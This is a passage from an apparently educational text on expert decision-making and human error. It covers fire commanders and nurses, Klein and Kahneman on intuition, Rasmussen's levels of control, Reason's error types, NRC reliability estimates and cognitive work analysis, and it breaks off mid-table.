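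The belt was made for a firefighter in a thick coat, so the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for taking the first option that seems good enough. Satisficing saves time, but the expert may miss a better option. Imagining an action also reveals only the problems that the expert thinks of.

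### The fire commanders

The researchers interviewed 26 commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. At 127 of these, or 81 per cent, the commanders recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually worked. They compared options at only 18 points, or less than 12 per cent, although the researchers had expected them to narrow their options to two and compare those. At the other 11 points, they had to invent something new.

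Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single fire, at an oil pumping station where a storage tank had burst in midwinter. The local fire chiefs were experts on house fires but had never seen anything like this, so they had no familiar pattern to recognise. They argued for two days about what to do, and it took a week to contain the fire, with help from consultants who had dealt with fires of that size.

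The figure of 81 per cent depends partly on how the researchers counted decisions. Commanders often insisted that they had not made one. The interviewers then asked about alternatives, including some that only a novice would be foolish enough to consider, and counted a decision if they could find at least two options. If many of those moments had only one sensible option, it's not surprising that commanders rarely compared. Klein's later studies, most of which concentrated on harder decisions, found lower shares, as Klein and colleagues report:

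| People studied | Decision points | Share handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced fire commanders, harder decisions only | 48 | 58% |
| New fire commanders, harder decisions only | 33 | 46% |
| Commanders at a forest fire | 110 | 51% |
| Cadets leading tank platoons | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

These studies used a strict test, in which a decision did not count as recognition if there was any sign that the person had compared options. Even so, Klein (2008) gives the usual range as 80 to 90 per cent, which fits the first study but not the others. For hard decisions, a more accurate estimate is that experienced people use recognition 50 to 60 per cent of the time.

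The first study has other limits. It relied on memory, and the researchers admit that commanders might have compared options without realising it. They did not formally check whether different analysts would classify the decisions the same way, although in later work analysts agreed about 90 per cent of the time. They also did not assess whether the commanders' decisions were correct. Klein reports that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance, which supports the claim that skilled people tend to think of good options early.

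### What each account would put on a screen

Multi-attribute choice is the scoring method behind the decision aids that Klein's school opposed. In its full form, it multiplies an option's score on each criterion by a weight for that criterion's importance, then adds the results. A nurse might give a weight of 0.6 to getting help quickly and 0.4 to keeping staff free for other patients. If calling the rapid response team scores 9 and 3 out of 10 on these criteria, its total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. If calling the junior doctor scores 5 and 7, its total is 5.8, and if waiting half an hour scores 1 and 9, its total is 4.2. Calling the team has the highest total, so the nurse should choose it.

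Arthur Elstein and his colleagues offer another account, in which clinicians diagnose by thinking of a few possible explanations and then looking for information that would confirm some and rule out others. A nurse who sees a grey, restless patient after surgery might suspect sepsis or internal bleeding, and check for a fever or blood in the wound drain. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that medical teachers often present this method as the ideal way to reason, but that recognition may better describe what clinicians do when time is short.

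A designer would build a different screen for each of these accounts. For multi-attribute choice, the screen would show a table of options with scores and adjustable weights. For hypothesis testing, it would list possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and suggest a test that could distinguish between them. For recognition, it would show how the patient had changed since midnight, mark anything unusual for the second day after that operation, and make the usual response easy to select.

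In 1988 Klein and colleagues recommended screens that help people see what is happening. They predicted that people under time pressure would ignore a list of options, or make worse decisions with one, but did not test this. Sivaraman's team has since built several kinds of display for doctors who treat sepsis, partly because a recommendation may have little effect on a doctor who has already reached a judgement.

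No single screen suits every decision. In Klein's studies, people relied on recognition more when they were experienced, time was short and conditions kept changing. They compared options more when they had abstract data, when different groups disagreed, or when they had to justify the choice. Recognition is risky when the task is to find the worst thing that could happen, such as an enemy's most damaging move, because the typical case comes to mind first. A hospital committee buying monitors should probably use the table of scores, but a nurse at a bedside will seldom have time for it.

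### The case against expert judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reason to doubt intuition after assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about the next candidate, and he called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, which Kahneman and Klein published in 2009, compares their opposing views and reviews the evidence behind them.

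Much of the evidence on Kahneman's side goes back to Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as success at college or whether a patient would become violent. The formulas used only part of the information that the professionals had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. A review of 136 later studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. The average advantage can be small. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that put it at 0.12 standard deviations. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula has the advantage of costing much less than a specialist.

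Formulas outperform people partly because people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He worked out a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements, much as Yang and Thompson later did for nurses. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike a formula, a clinician may give different answers to the same case on different days.

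The advantage of such formulas over doctors is often modest. A 2016 meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, includes nine physicians who estimated the chance of heart disease. Formulas that copied these physicians did 0.07 better on a correlation scale. Formulas that copied 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant did slightly worse than the doctors.

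Experts also differ from one another, partly because of random error. Averaging several people's forecasts usually gives a better result than a typical individual's forecast, and Mellers and colleagues attribute nearly all of that improvement to errors cancelling out. A designer who models one expert also copies that person's errors. Choosing the most confident expert does not reliably avoid this problem. In the study by Yang and colleagues, experienced nurses were more confident in their judgements than students, but no more accurate.

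However, formulas have a weaker record in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies that compared doctors with statistical rules on the same patients. In 36 of 46 comparisons, rules and doctors missed a similar proportion of cases. The rules missed more in eight and fewer in the other two, but in those two they raised more false alarms. In one study of 7,940 emergency patients, doctors' own estimates picked up 69 per cent of those with a blood clot in the lung, compared with 68 per cent for a widely used scoring rule.

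Most of these studies had weaknesses, although Sanders and colleagues think the most common one probably favoured the rules. The doctors may have done better than Meehl's psychologists because they were judging an illness that was already present, in a patient they could examine. Many of Meehl's professionals had to predict what someone would do months or years later.

### When intuition deserves trust

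Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, but found they could explain both kinds of evidence with one argument. They start from Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A cue brings information to mind from memory, and that information provides the answer. A nurse who sees that a baby is ill does much the same thing as a child who sees that an animal is a dog.

If intuition is recognition, it can only be reliable in situations where cues go with particular outcomes often enough for a person to learn the connection. The connection doesn't have to be certain. In poker, for example, some bets are better than others even though good players lose many hands.

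The person must also have had a chance to learn the cues, which takes practice and quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can make people's judgement worse. In the early twentieth century, one physician often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with his fingers, and didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them did develop typhoid, because he had infected them, and each case made him trust his intuition more.

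People have intuitions even when they have had no chance to learn. Suppose you hear that a student could read fluently at four, and you have to guess her final university grades. Most people immediately think of grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. This guess can feel as certain as a skilled judgement, because confidence often depends on whether the information forms a coherent story, and weak evidence can easily form one.

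Kahneman and Klein conclude that you should decide whether to trust an intuition by looking at the situation and how the person learned to judge it, rather than how sure the person feels. Their argument also explains why formulas outperform people when cues are weak: a formula can detect a faint pattern across many cases and apply it consistently. Formulas also do better when cues are almost perfect, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

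The two conditions are hard to check in advance, since people may not know whether a useful cue exists until someone finds it. They also apply to particular judgements, and most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job but not others. When James Shanteau reviewed research on expertise in 1992, he listed nurses among both the professions with good judgement and those with poor judgement.

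### Four people and their judgements

A fire commander meets both conditions in ordinary building fires. Burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, and commanders soon see the results of their actions. For example, if the hoses are reaching the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. One commander who saw no change after about half a minute began to suspect the fire was somewhere else. A commander's intuition deserves much less trust in an unfamiliar kind of fire, such as the one at the pumping station.

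The ward nurse is a mixed case. Illness produces regular signs, so a nurse can learn to recognise a patient who is deteriorating, but feedback is less dependable. The nurse's shift may end before the outcome is clear, and if the team treats the patient successfully, nobody can be sure what would have happened without the call. Predicting the distant future is harder still. *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* reports that clinicians' estimates of how long dying cancer patients will live are mostly inaccurate and tend to be too optimistic. A nurse who correctly judges that a patient needs help tonight could therefore still badly misjudge how many weeks the patient has left.

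A political forecaster who looks many years ahead meets neither condition. History depends on too many accidents to be predicted that far ahead, and by the time a forecast proves wrong, the forecaster may have found ways to explain the error away. Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-range predictions for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

People can do better with forecasts about the nearer future. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team in forecasting tournaments run by American intelligence agencies, with questions such as whether there would be naval clashes in the South China Sea. Volunteers gave probabilities, updated them and received quick feedback once the outcome was known. According to Mellers and colleagues, training made forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate in each year, and people who worked in teams did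 better than those who worked alone.

The last person is a nurse reviewing the output of an unfamiliar AI. Suppose the hospital has just installed the software, and on its first night it rates the grey patient as low risk. The nurse has to judge both whether the patient is ill and whether the AI is likely to be wrong. Years on the ward help with the first question but not much with the second, because the nurse hasn't yet seen which patients this AI misjudges. It might, for example, do badly when nobody has updated the record for hours. But the nurse could only learn such a pattern from many cases with known outcomes, which overseers often don't get, and a software update could change the pattern.

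In the first weeks with the AI, then, nurses should give very little weight to their feeling about whether it is reliable, and much more to what they can see at the bedside. But when the AI predicts an emergency many hours ahead and the patient still looks well, nurses have nothing of their own to check the prediction against.

### Whose knowledge to model

Researchers should choose experts for the particular judgement they want to model, and ask how each person learned whether their judgements were right. On a ward, a nurse who has also worked in the rapid response team may be a better choice than a more senior nurse who rarely hears what happened to patients after they left the ward. Naturalistic researchers usually identify experts from colleagues' opinions, such as a firefighter's remark that a fire would have done less damage if a certain captain had been there. This is reasonable when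 colleagues can see the results of each other's work, but otherwise they may be choosing the person with the best reputation.

The cues that experts notice are the part of their knowledge most worth modelling, particularly when nobody records them. For example, a few of the signs of infection described by the neonatal nurses Crandall studied were the opposite of the signs in adults. Experts' expectations about what will happen next are also worth recording, because experts use them to notice when a case doesn't fit.

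Experts' views on how much each cue should count are less valuable. Mellers and colleagues describe several scholars' proposal that people identify the cues and a formula combines them. The formula needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome and fairly stable conditions. A hospital that meets these requirements can use its records to set each cue's weight instead of asking nurses to estimate it.

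Researchers should also test the experts' choice of cues. In *Prediction of persistent shoulder pain in general practice*, a panel of clinicians agreed on what predicts lasting pain, but two scoring systems built from their answers did worse than one derived from patient data. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the data did not include exactly the variables the panel had asked for. A ward that wanted to use "looks greyer than yesterday" as a warning sign would have the same problem, and its nurses would first have to start recording it.

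## Levels of control in skilled work, and the errors that belong to each

Klein's model describes how experts decide, but much of a nurse's work requires no decisions. Wrapping a blood pressure cuff round an arm, for example, takes hardly any thought. At the other extreme, a patient's condition sometimes fits no pattern the nurse knows, and the nurse has to work out what is going on. Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) covers this whole range by distinguishing three ways in which people guide their actions. The psychologist James Reason later used these distinctions to classify errors, and safety engineers now use related ideas to estimate how often people will fail at a task.

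### Skills, rules and knowledge

Skill-based control is practised routine. Once someone intends to do something, such as ride a bicycle or play a familiar piece of music, the movements follow smoothly without conscious attention. Many of these movements are too fast to correct by watching the result, so the brain has to predict what will happen. Conscious thought only adjusts them in general terms, as when a cyclist thinks "be careful, the road is slippery". People usually can't describe how they do such things, which is one reason researchers miss these skills in interviews.

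In rule-based control, a person applies a stored rule to a familiar situation. They may have learned the rule from experience, a colleague or a written procedure, and can usually state it. They may not think about the goal, because the rule has worked before.

People use knowledge-based control when they have no rule for the situation. They have to state the goal, use their understanding of the system to predict what different plans would do, and choose between them. Experts use knowledge at every level, but here the term refers to reasoning from an understanding of how something works. This reasoning is slow, and people can keep only a few parts of a problem in mind at once. Rasmussen observed that they therefore prefer a chain of simple steps and seldom go back to check an earlier one.

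The same instrument can guide action in all three ways. Rasmussen gives the example of a meter that shows how much liquid is flowing through a pipe:

- An operator who adjusts a valve to keep the needle on a mark is using the reading as a **signal**, a continuous measurement that guides movement and has no further meaning.
- If the valve is closed and the meter still shows some flow, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter. The reading is now a **sign**, which calls up a stored action.
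- If the meter still shows flow after that, the operator starts to think about the pipes and suspects a leak. The reading has become a **symbol**, which stands for something in the system that the operator can reason about.

People find it hard to switch from signs to symbols. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the reactor was losing water while a gauge showed a high water level. One operator told Congress that he had put the reading down to too much water because he was interpreting the gauge by the emergency procedure, whose writers had considered only the accidents they expected. Another operator said that the crew had been trying to find the right procedure. Nobody had written one, so the crew needed to reason about the reactor instead of looking for a rule.

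### One night on the ward

To give a patient oxygen, a ward nurse turns a knob until a ball in a tube floats level with the mark for two litres a minute. The nurse can chat to the patient while doing this. This is skill-based control, and the ball's position is a signal.

At midnight another patient's early warning score is six. The ward's rule is to call the rapid response team for any score above five, so the nurse calls. The score is a sign, and the nurse doesn't need to know why those measurements indicate danger.

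At two o'clock, the man who had bowel surgery two days ago looks greyer than before, but his score is only three and his pulse is normal. No rule covers this. The nurse remembers that he takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Internal bleeding would normally make his heart beat faster to keep his blood pressure up, but the drug could prevent this, so a normal pulse doesn't rule out bleeding. The nurse is now using the pulse as a symbol. The nurse checks his wound drain and urine output, then calls the doctor and explains the concern.

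The levels overlap in practice. The nurse fits the cuff by routine while reasoning about the bleeding. The level of control also changes with experience, so a student might have to reason through something that the nurse handles by rule. *Revisualizing the Decision Ladder in Terms of Flow* (2026) compares the levels to the branches of a tree. In its example from music, familiar blues patterns are the rules, and the smaller branches that grow from them are the chords and picking patterns that a musician plays by skill.

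### The decision ladder

Rasmussen also drew a diagram of the steps between noticing something and acting on it, which he called the decision ladder. It is shaped like a stepladder, and a person who takes every step goes up the left side and down the right. On the way up, the nurse with the grey patient becomes alert to a change, gathers information, and identifies the patient's condition. At the top, the nurse considers what the condition could lead to and decides which goal matters most. On the way down, the nurse chooses a task, plans how to do it, and carries it out.

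Experts often skip steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. When a drip alarm sounds, the nurse goes almost straight from the alert to changing the empty bag. When the score reaches six, the nurse goes from gathering information to a known task. In a recognition-primed decision, the expert identifies the situation and takes the typical action without weighing up goals. The nurse works through all the steps only when the problem is unfamiliar, and even then may jump back and forth between them.

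Hollnagel classes an early version of the decision ladder (1979) as a theory that generalises from observations of how people decide. Analysts now also use the ladder to plan work. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (2010), an Australian defence report, explains that the ladder covers what needs to be done, regardless of who does it or how, while Klein's model describes one strategy that experts use. A designer can therefore mark which steps on the ladder a nurse will do and which a computer will do.

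Researchers also use the ladder to record individual decisions. In *Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control*, Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015) asked airline controllers to think aloud as they dealt with a severe, unfamiliar disruption in a simulation. The researchers then marked on the ladder where each controller was making sense of the problem, evaluating options or planning what to do.

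### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason defined an error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal" (quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*). He called an error a slip or lapse if the person didn't do what they planned, and a mistake if the plan was wrong. As *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) explains, he placed slips and lapses at the skill-based level and divided mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones.

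**Slips and lapses** happen when attention is elsewhere. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, an experienced nurse describes a patient who had always taken co-codamol, which combines codeine with paracetamol, until a doctor changed his prescription to codeine alone. The nurse saw "codeine" on the chart but was busy and gave him co-codamol out of habit. People often notice a slip quickly because the result isn't what they intended, but they may miss it when both tablets are white and look alike. A lapse, such as forgetting to go back and check a patient, is harder to notice because nothing happens to draw attention to it. It helps to make the packets look different, have nurses scan a barcode that the computer checks against the prescription, and set reminders for steps people forget. Telling nurses to be careful does little good because they already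 know what they should do.

**Rule-based mistakes** happen when someone misjudges the situation, applies the wrong rule or misremembers the right one (Johnson, University of Glasgow teaching material). For example, the nurse might see the grey patient's score of three and follow the usual rule to check again in four hours. These mistakes are harder to detect than slips because the person's actions go as planned. The nurse may not realise until the patient gets worse or a colleague questions the decision. Designers can show when a rule may not apply, for instance by putting a warning next to the score of any patient on a beta blocker. Training should include exceptions, as the Cincinnati sepsis course did with its "garden path" case.

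**Knowledge-based mistakes** come from gaps in a person's understanding, or from having too much to think about. In the same study of medication errors, a newly qualified nurse misunderstood how to count doses of a "when required" medicine over 24 hours, which nobody had explained properly. People often find these mistakes the hardest to detect alone, because they check the plan with the same faulty understanding that produced it. A colleague looking at the problem afresh may see what is wrong. Giving people the missing information and showing them how the parts of a system affect one another also helps. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *Ecological Interface Design*, proposed displays that support all three levels of control without making people reason more than the task requires.

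Slips and lapses are the most common errors in some hospital studies. In the medication study, nurses reported 16 slips and lapses, four knowledge-based mistakes and one rule-based mistake. In *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*, slips were the most common of the 105 errors that 34 junior doctors reported.

However, people can only report errors they know about, so these studies probably undercount mistakes. Researchers can reduce this problem by watching people work. Tallentire, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, filmed junior doctors treating simulated emergencies and classified their errors by Reason's types. They also filmed the discussions afterwards, which is useful because the same action can be different types of error. Giving a patient co-codamol is a slip if the nurse knew about the new prescription,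 but a mistake if nobody had told them.

### Why experts still make errors

Practice makes some errors less likely and others more likely. An experienced nurse knows more rules and understands illness better than a beginner, but also has stronger habits. The nurse who gave the wrong painkiller had more than five years' experience. A beginner who had never given that patient co-codamol could not have made the error out of habit.

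*Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care in India, summarises research as showing that people at all levels of expertise make errors at about the same rate, except absolute beginners, who make many more. Experts' errors, however, are easier to recover from. The guidelines therefore recommend that hospitals plan to correct errors as well as prevent them. *Recovery at the edge of error*, by Patel, Cohen and colleagues, also argues that aiming for zero errors is impractical, and proposes a framework for studying how clinicians recover from errors.

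Two medical studies are consistent with similar error rates at different levels of experience, but neither proves that the rates are similar. *Improving junior doctor medicine prescribing and patient safety* compared 14 junior doctors in a surgical department with 15 more experienced ones. On average, the juniors made errors in 13.07 per cent of the items they prescribed, and the experienced doctors in 12.88 per cent. But the juniors had received special training with video feedback, which may have narrowed the gap.

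The other study, *Wearable technology-based metrics for predicting operator performance during cardiac catheterisation*, simulated threading a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels. Experts made an average of 9 errors on their first attempt and novices made 11. On the final attempt, experts made 15 and novices still made 11. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the results varied so much within each group that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

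The prescribing figures also raise doubt about whether experts catch more of their own slips. If experienced doctors did, they should have left fewer errors in their prescriptions, unless they were also prescribing for more difficult patients. Experts may recover better when they get quick feedback. The officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house noticed within moments that the fire wasn't responding as it should. A doctor who writes a prescription and moves on to the next patient doesn't get that kind of feedback.

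Recovering from errors takes up a good deal of ordinary working time. In *Error handling in office work with computers*, Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues observed 198 clerical employees in Germany and recorded 1,155 errors. The employees spent about 10 per cent of their computer time dealing with them.

In hospitals, recovering from an error can also depend on who has the authority to correct it. Najafi Ghezeljeh, Ashghali Farahani and Kafami Ladani (2023), in *Attempting to protect self and patient*, interviewed 20 intensive care nurses and nursing managers. Besides identifying and analysing an error, the nurses had to work out who should correct it. They worried about the patient, but also about themselves and their professional standing. A hospital that punishes every error may therefore discourage nurses from getting help in time to correct them.

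Making errors in training can help too. In the randomised trial *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, instructors guided trainee emergency doctors into making errors as they learned to read brain scans. Trainees who made more errors during training made fewer when they later read new scans.

### How engineers estimate the chance of failure

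Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. Nuclear engineers combine these estimates with the failure rates of pumps and valves to calculate the risk of an accident. A current method is the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2022.

The analyst first describes the situation and picks out the tasks that people must get right. Each task can fail at up to five stages: detecting information, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the action, and coordinating with other teams. For each stage that the task needs, the analyst calculates the probability of failure:

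P = P₀ × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R

P₀ is the base probability, which depends on how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and how complete and reliable the information is. Each w is a weight for something that makes failure more likely, such as interruptions or a badly designed display. A weight of 2 on its own doubles the probability. R is the recovery factor, which is 1 unless people have a realistic chance to notice the failure and correct it in time.

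Although the method is for nuclear plants, the ward nurse can show how the sums work. Suppose the nurse has to realise that the grey patient is deteriorating and call for help. The problem is unfamiliar, so the base probability for understanding is 0.1. The other stages are routine and have the lowest values that the method allows. The nurse is also short of time and keeps getting interrupted. With R at 1, the NRC's tables give these results:

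| Stage | Base probability | Weight for frequent interruptions | Weight for time pressure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | 0.0001 | 4 | 2 | 0.0005 |
| Understanding it | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Deciding what to do | 0.001 | 1.7 | 1.15 | 0.0019 |
| Making the call | 0.0001 | 4 | 3 | 0.0006 |

For understanding, the calculation is 0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 1) = 0.27. The nurse succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so the analyst multiplies the chances of success and subtracts the result from 1:

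1 − (0.9995 × 0.73 × 0.9981 × 0.9994) ≈ 0.27

The nurse might also do everything correctly but too late. The method treats this separately, as the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. If that probability is 0.05, the total probability of failure is 1 − (0.73 × 0.95), or about 0.31.

An analyst can use the same calculation to compare improvements. If the nurse had trained for this situation but seldom met it, the base probability for understanding would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and the chance of failure, leaving aside lateness, would fall from 27 to 3 per cent. Stopping the interruptions without the training would reduce that chance only to about 20 per cent. If the situation were completely routine, with no interruptions or time pressure, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent.

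The method doesn't use Rasmussen's levels directly, but its error probabilities are consistent with them. Understanding is 100 times as likely to fail in an unfamiliar situation as in a routine one. When someone has to break away from a trained routine, as the busy nurse who gave co-codamol had to, the base probability of carrying out the action wrongly is 0.1, compared with a minimum of 0.0001.

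### How far to trust the numbers

Rasmussen complained in 1983 that reliability engineers had made "several premature attempts" to quantify human performance because they urgently needed predictions. He thought that quantitative models worked best for skill- and rule-based tasks, which are also the easiest to study in experiments. Reasoning about an unfamiliar problem is much harder to model. It has the highest failure probabilities in the NRC's tables, and those estimates are therefore among the hardest to check.

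The NRC acknowledges that it has little data. Its staff filled gaps by interpolation and engineering judgement. Where research suggested that something affects performance but gave no usable error rates, they entered a placeholder weight of 1.1 or 1.2. Every staffing problem in the tables, including a shortage of staff, has a weight of 1.1. An analyst who treated this weight as a measured effect would conclude that a shortage of nurses raises the chance of failure by only 10 per cent. The lowest base probabilities also apply only if a team checks its own work, which a nurse alone at night can't do.

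Another weakness is that the formula adds the effects of different problems, which the NRC acknowledges may be wrong when they interact. The formula also has no upper limit. The tables give a weight of 30 to diagnosing a problem while doing another demanding task, so an unfamiliar problem would have a "probability" of 0.1 × 30 = 3, which is impossible. The NRC has since paid PNNL, an American national laboratory, to evaluate the formula's technical basis.

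Different analysts can also get different answers for the same event. An analyst has to decide whether a situation is unfamiliar or merely uncommon, and in the example that choice changes the result ninefold. The original version of IDHEAS was meant to reduce this variation (Liao, 2015, *Insights from Pilot Testing of the IDHEAS HRA Method*). The NRC now asks analysts to write down the reasons for each choice so that others can challenge them. But when six analysts tried the newer version in 2019, they skipped the early steps where much of the disagreement arises, and the NRC says the exercise did not validate the method.

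Defenders of the method can reply that engineers must assume something about the operators, and that leaving them out of the calculation amounts to assuming they never fail. The NRC is also collecting results from simulator training, which should gradually replace some of the guesses. The method is probably most useful for comparing two designs for the same task, since some of the errors in the numbers will affect both. It is much less reliable for predicting whether a nurse will fail 3 or 10 per cent of the time.

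### The objection to "human error"

Some researchers object to the idea of human error. They argue that people apply the label after something has gone wrong, and that it describes the outcome without explaining it. The operators at Three Mile Island interpreted the gauge as their procedure had taught them to. If the system had contained too much water, the same interpretation would have been good practice. An investigator who writes "human error" and stops there will miss the problems with the procedure and the gauge. David Woods made this point at Bellagio.

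Rasmussen accepted part of this argument. He held that an event is an error only in relation to what somebody intended or what the system is for. Reason agreed that blaming individuals does little to prevent the next accident. As *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* explains, he recommended a systems approach, which treats errors as consequences of working conditions rather than causes.

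The objection is strongest against investigations that end by blaming a person. It is weaker against Reason's error types, which can help an investigator find out what to change. After a slip, the hospital should look at packaging and interruptions, and after a knowledge-based mistake, it should ask what the nurse had no way of knowing. The NRC's factors also mostly describe the work, such as its displays, procedures and training. The NRC still calls the result a "human error probability", although a badly designed task may account for most of it.

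### The cases that AI leaves to people

Rasmussen recognised that automated plants still need people to handle situations nobody foresaw. AI extends this division of labour to work such as nursing, where people used to handle the routine cases too.

Giving routine patients to an AI could make a nurse's record look worse. Suppose a nurse assesses 1,000 patients, of whom 950 are routine and 50 are unfamiliar. If the base probabilities of a failure in understanding are 1 in 1,000 for routine patients and 1 in 10 for unfamiliar ones, the nurse would misunderstand about six patients, or 0.6 per cent. If an AI took over the routine patients and never got one wrong, the nurse would still misunderstand five of the remaining 50, or 10 per cent. The ward would have about one fewer failure, but the nurse's failure rate would be almost 17 times as high, even though the nurse was no worse at the job.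 A manager who looked only at that rate might wrongly conclude that the nurse needed replacing.

This assumes that the AI can identify unfamiliar patients. The grey patient on a beta blocker has a normal pulse and a low score, so an AI might classify him as routine and never alert the nurse.

Even when the nurse sees the AI's output, they may use it as a sign, calling for help when the screen turns red and moving on when it stays green. This is quick, and it works as long as the AI is right. To notice that the AI is wrong, the nurse has to treat its output as a symbol and ask which measurements it used and whether the beta blocker could have distorted the result. The nurse can't do this if the screen shows only a risk score. Later sections cover the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, and what happens to skills people no longer practise.

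Hospitals should also be careful how they use the time that AI saves. If routine patients need less attention, managers may be tempted to give each nurse more patients, but the unfamiliar cases that remain need long stretches of uninterrupted thought. In the NRC's tables, diagnosing a problem while doing another task has a weight of 3 if the other task is easy and 30 if it is demanding. The exact figures are doubtful, but a nurse working out why one patient looks grey while looking after 15 others is more likely to get it wrong.

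## Modelling the work instead of the worker

Designers can learn only part of what they need to know by interviewing experienced nurses, because nurses learn mostly from the patients they have met. Cognitive work analysis, which grew out of Rasmussen's research at Risø, starts instead with the constraints on the work, which are limits on what can happen or what people may do. Designers can then show those constraints on a screen.

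### The argument for modelling the work

Vicente and Rasmussen start from the premise that designers cannot foresee every dangerous event, the same point that first drew Rasmussen's attention to operators. Operators meet some events often and have the skills to deal with them. Other events are rare, but designers expected them and provided a procedure or an automatic control. A third kind is rare and nobody expected it. Engineers design a nuclear plant around a list of representative accidents that they judge likely and severe enough to consider, so some dangerous combinations of faults will always be missing from the list.

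Their next premise is that these unexpected events cause the worst accidents. The Risø group had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents. In *Cognitive Work Analysis*, the Australian defence scientist Neelam Naikar (2011) reports that human error accounted for about three quarters of them, and that the errors arose in situations designers could not have anticipated. In nearly all cases, people could have coped if they had known the true state of the system. That is easier to judge after an accident than during one. A review of accidents also leaves out unexpected events that people handled well, so it can't show how often such events end badly.

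The third premise is that experts' routines and written procedures cover only what has happened before or what somebody has imagined. The same limit applies when a designer lists likely faults and displays the information needed to diagnose each one. This premise is a little too strong, since experience can help in new situations, as it did for the fire officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house.

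The last premise is that a working system meets many constraints, set by the laws of nature and by how people built it, and that a fault breaks at least one. Suppose 10 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 6 flow out. The tank should gain 4 litres a minute. If it gains only 1, the other 3 must be going somewhere else. An operator who can see all three rates can notice the leak even if they have never met one before and the designer never thought of it.

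Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that a display should show the constraints, so that operators can reason about any event. They add a principle from control theory, that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls. A display can hold part of that model, so the operator has less to remember. The argument is convincing for detecting problems but weaker for deciding what to do about them, because a broken constraint may have several causes and each may need a different response.

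### The abstraction hierarchy

Analysts find the constraints by drawing an abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system on several levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. Rasmussen based it partly on a 1973 study of how people find faults. Six technicians talked aloud as they repaired eight kinds of electronic instrument, each with one fault. They kept shifting between what the instrument was for and what its parts were doing, and between the whole instrument and single components. Rasmussen wanted a description that would support this kind of reasoning for any fault.

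Naikar reproduces Hajdukiewicz's 1998 hierarchy of the human body, which designers could use for a surgical team's display. The table adapts it for the man on the ward who had bowel surgery.

| Level | What the analyst describes | For this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Keeping conditions inside the body steady enough for the organs to survive |
| Abstract function | Quantities that have to balance | Oxygen delivered and oxygen used; fluid gained and fluid lost |
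| Generalised function | Processes that maintain those balances | Breathing and circulation |
| Physical function | What each part does, and its limits | The heart pumps blood, but a beta blocker limits how fast it can beat |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like | Skin colour, a swollen abdomen, blood in the wound drain |

Moving up a level explains why something matters, and moving down explains how it happens. The nurse might start at the bottom with the grey skin. Vessels in the skin may have tightened, which helps keep the heart and brain supplied when the body is short of blood. That suggests a problem with the fluid balance, which threatens the organs. The nurse can then move back down and look for places where the patient could be losing blood.

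Analysts often add a second dimension that divides the system into smaller parts. For the body, this runs from the whole person through organs and tissues to cells. A designer of a ward display could probably stop at the organs, since a nurse can't act on a single cell.

### The five phases

The abstraction hierarchy belongs to the first of five phases in cognitive work analysis. Each phase deals with a different kind of constraint and gives designers something different:

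| Phase | What the analyst works out | What it delivers for the ward |
|---|---|---|
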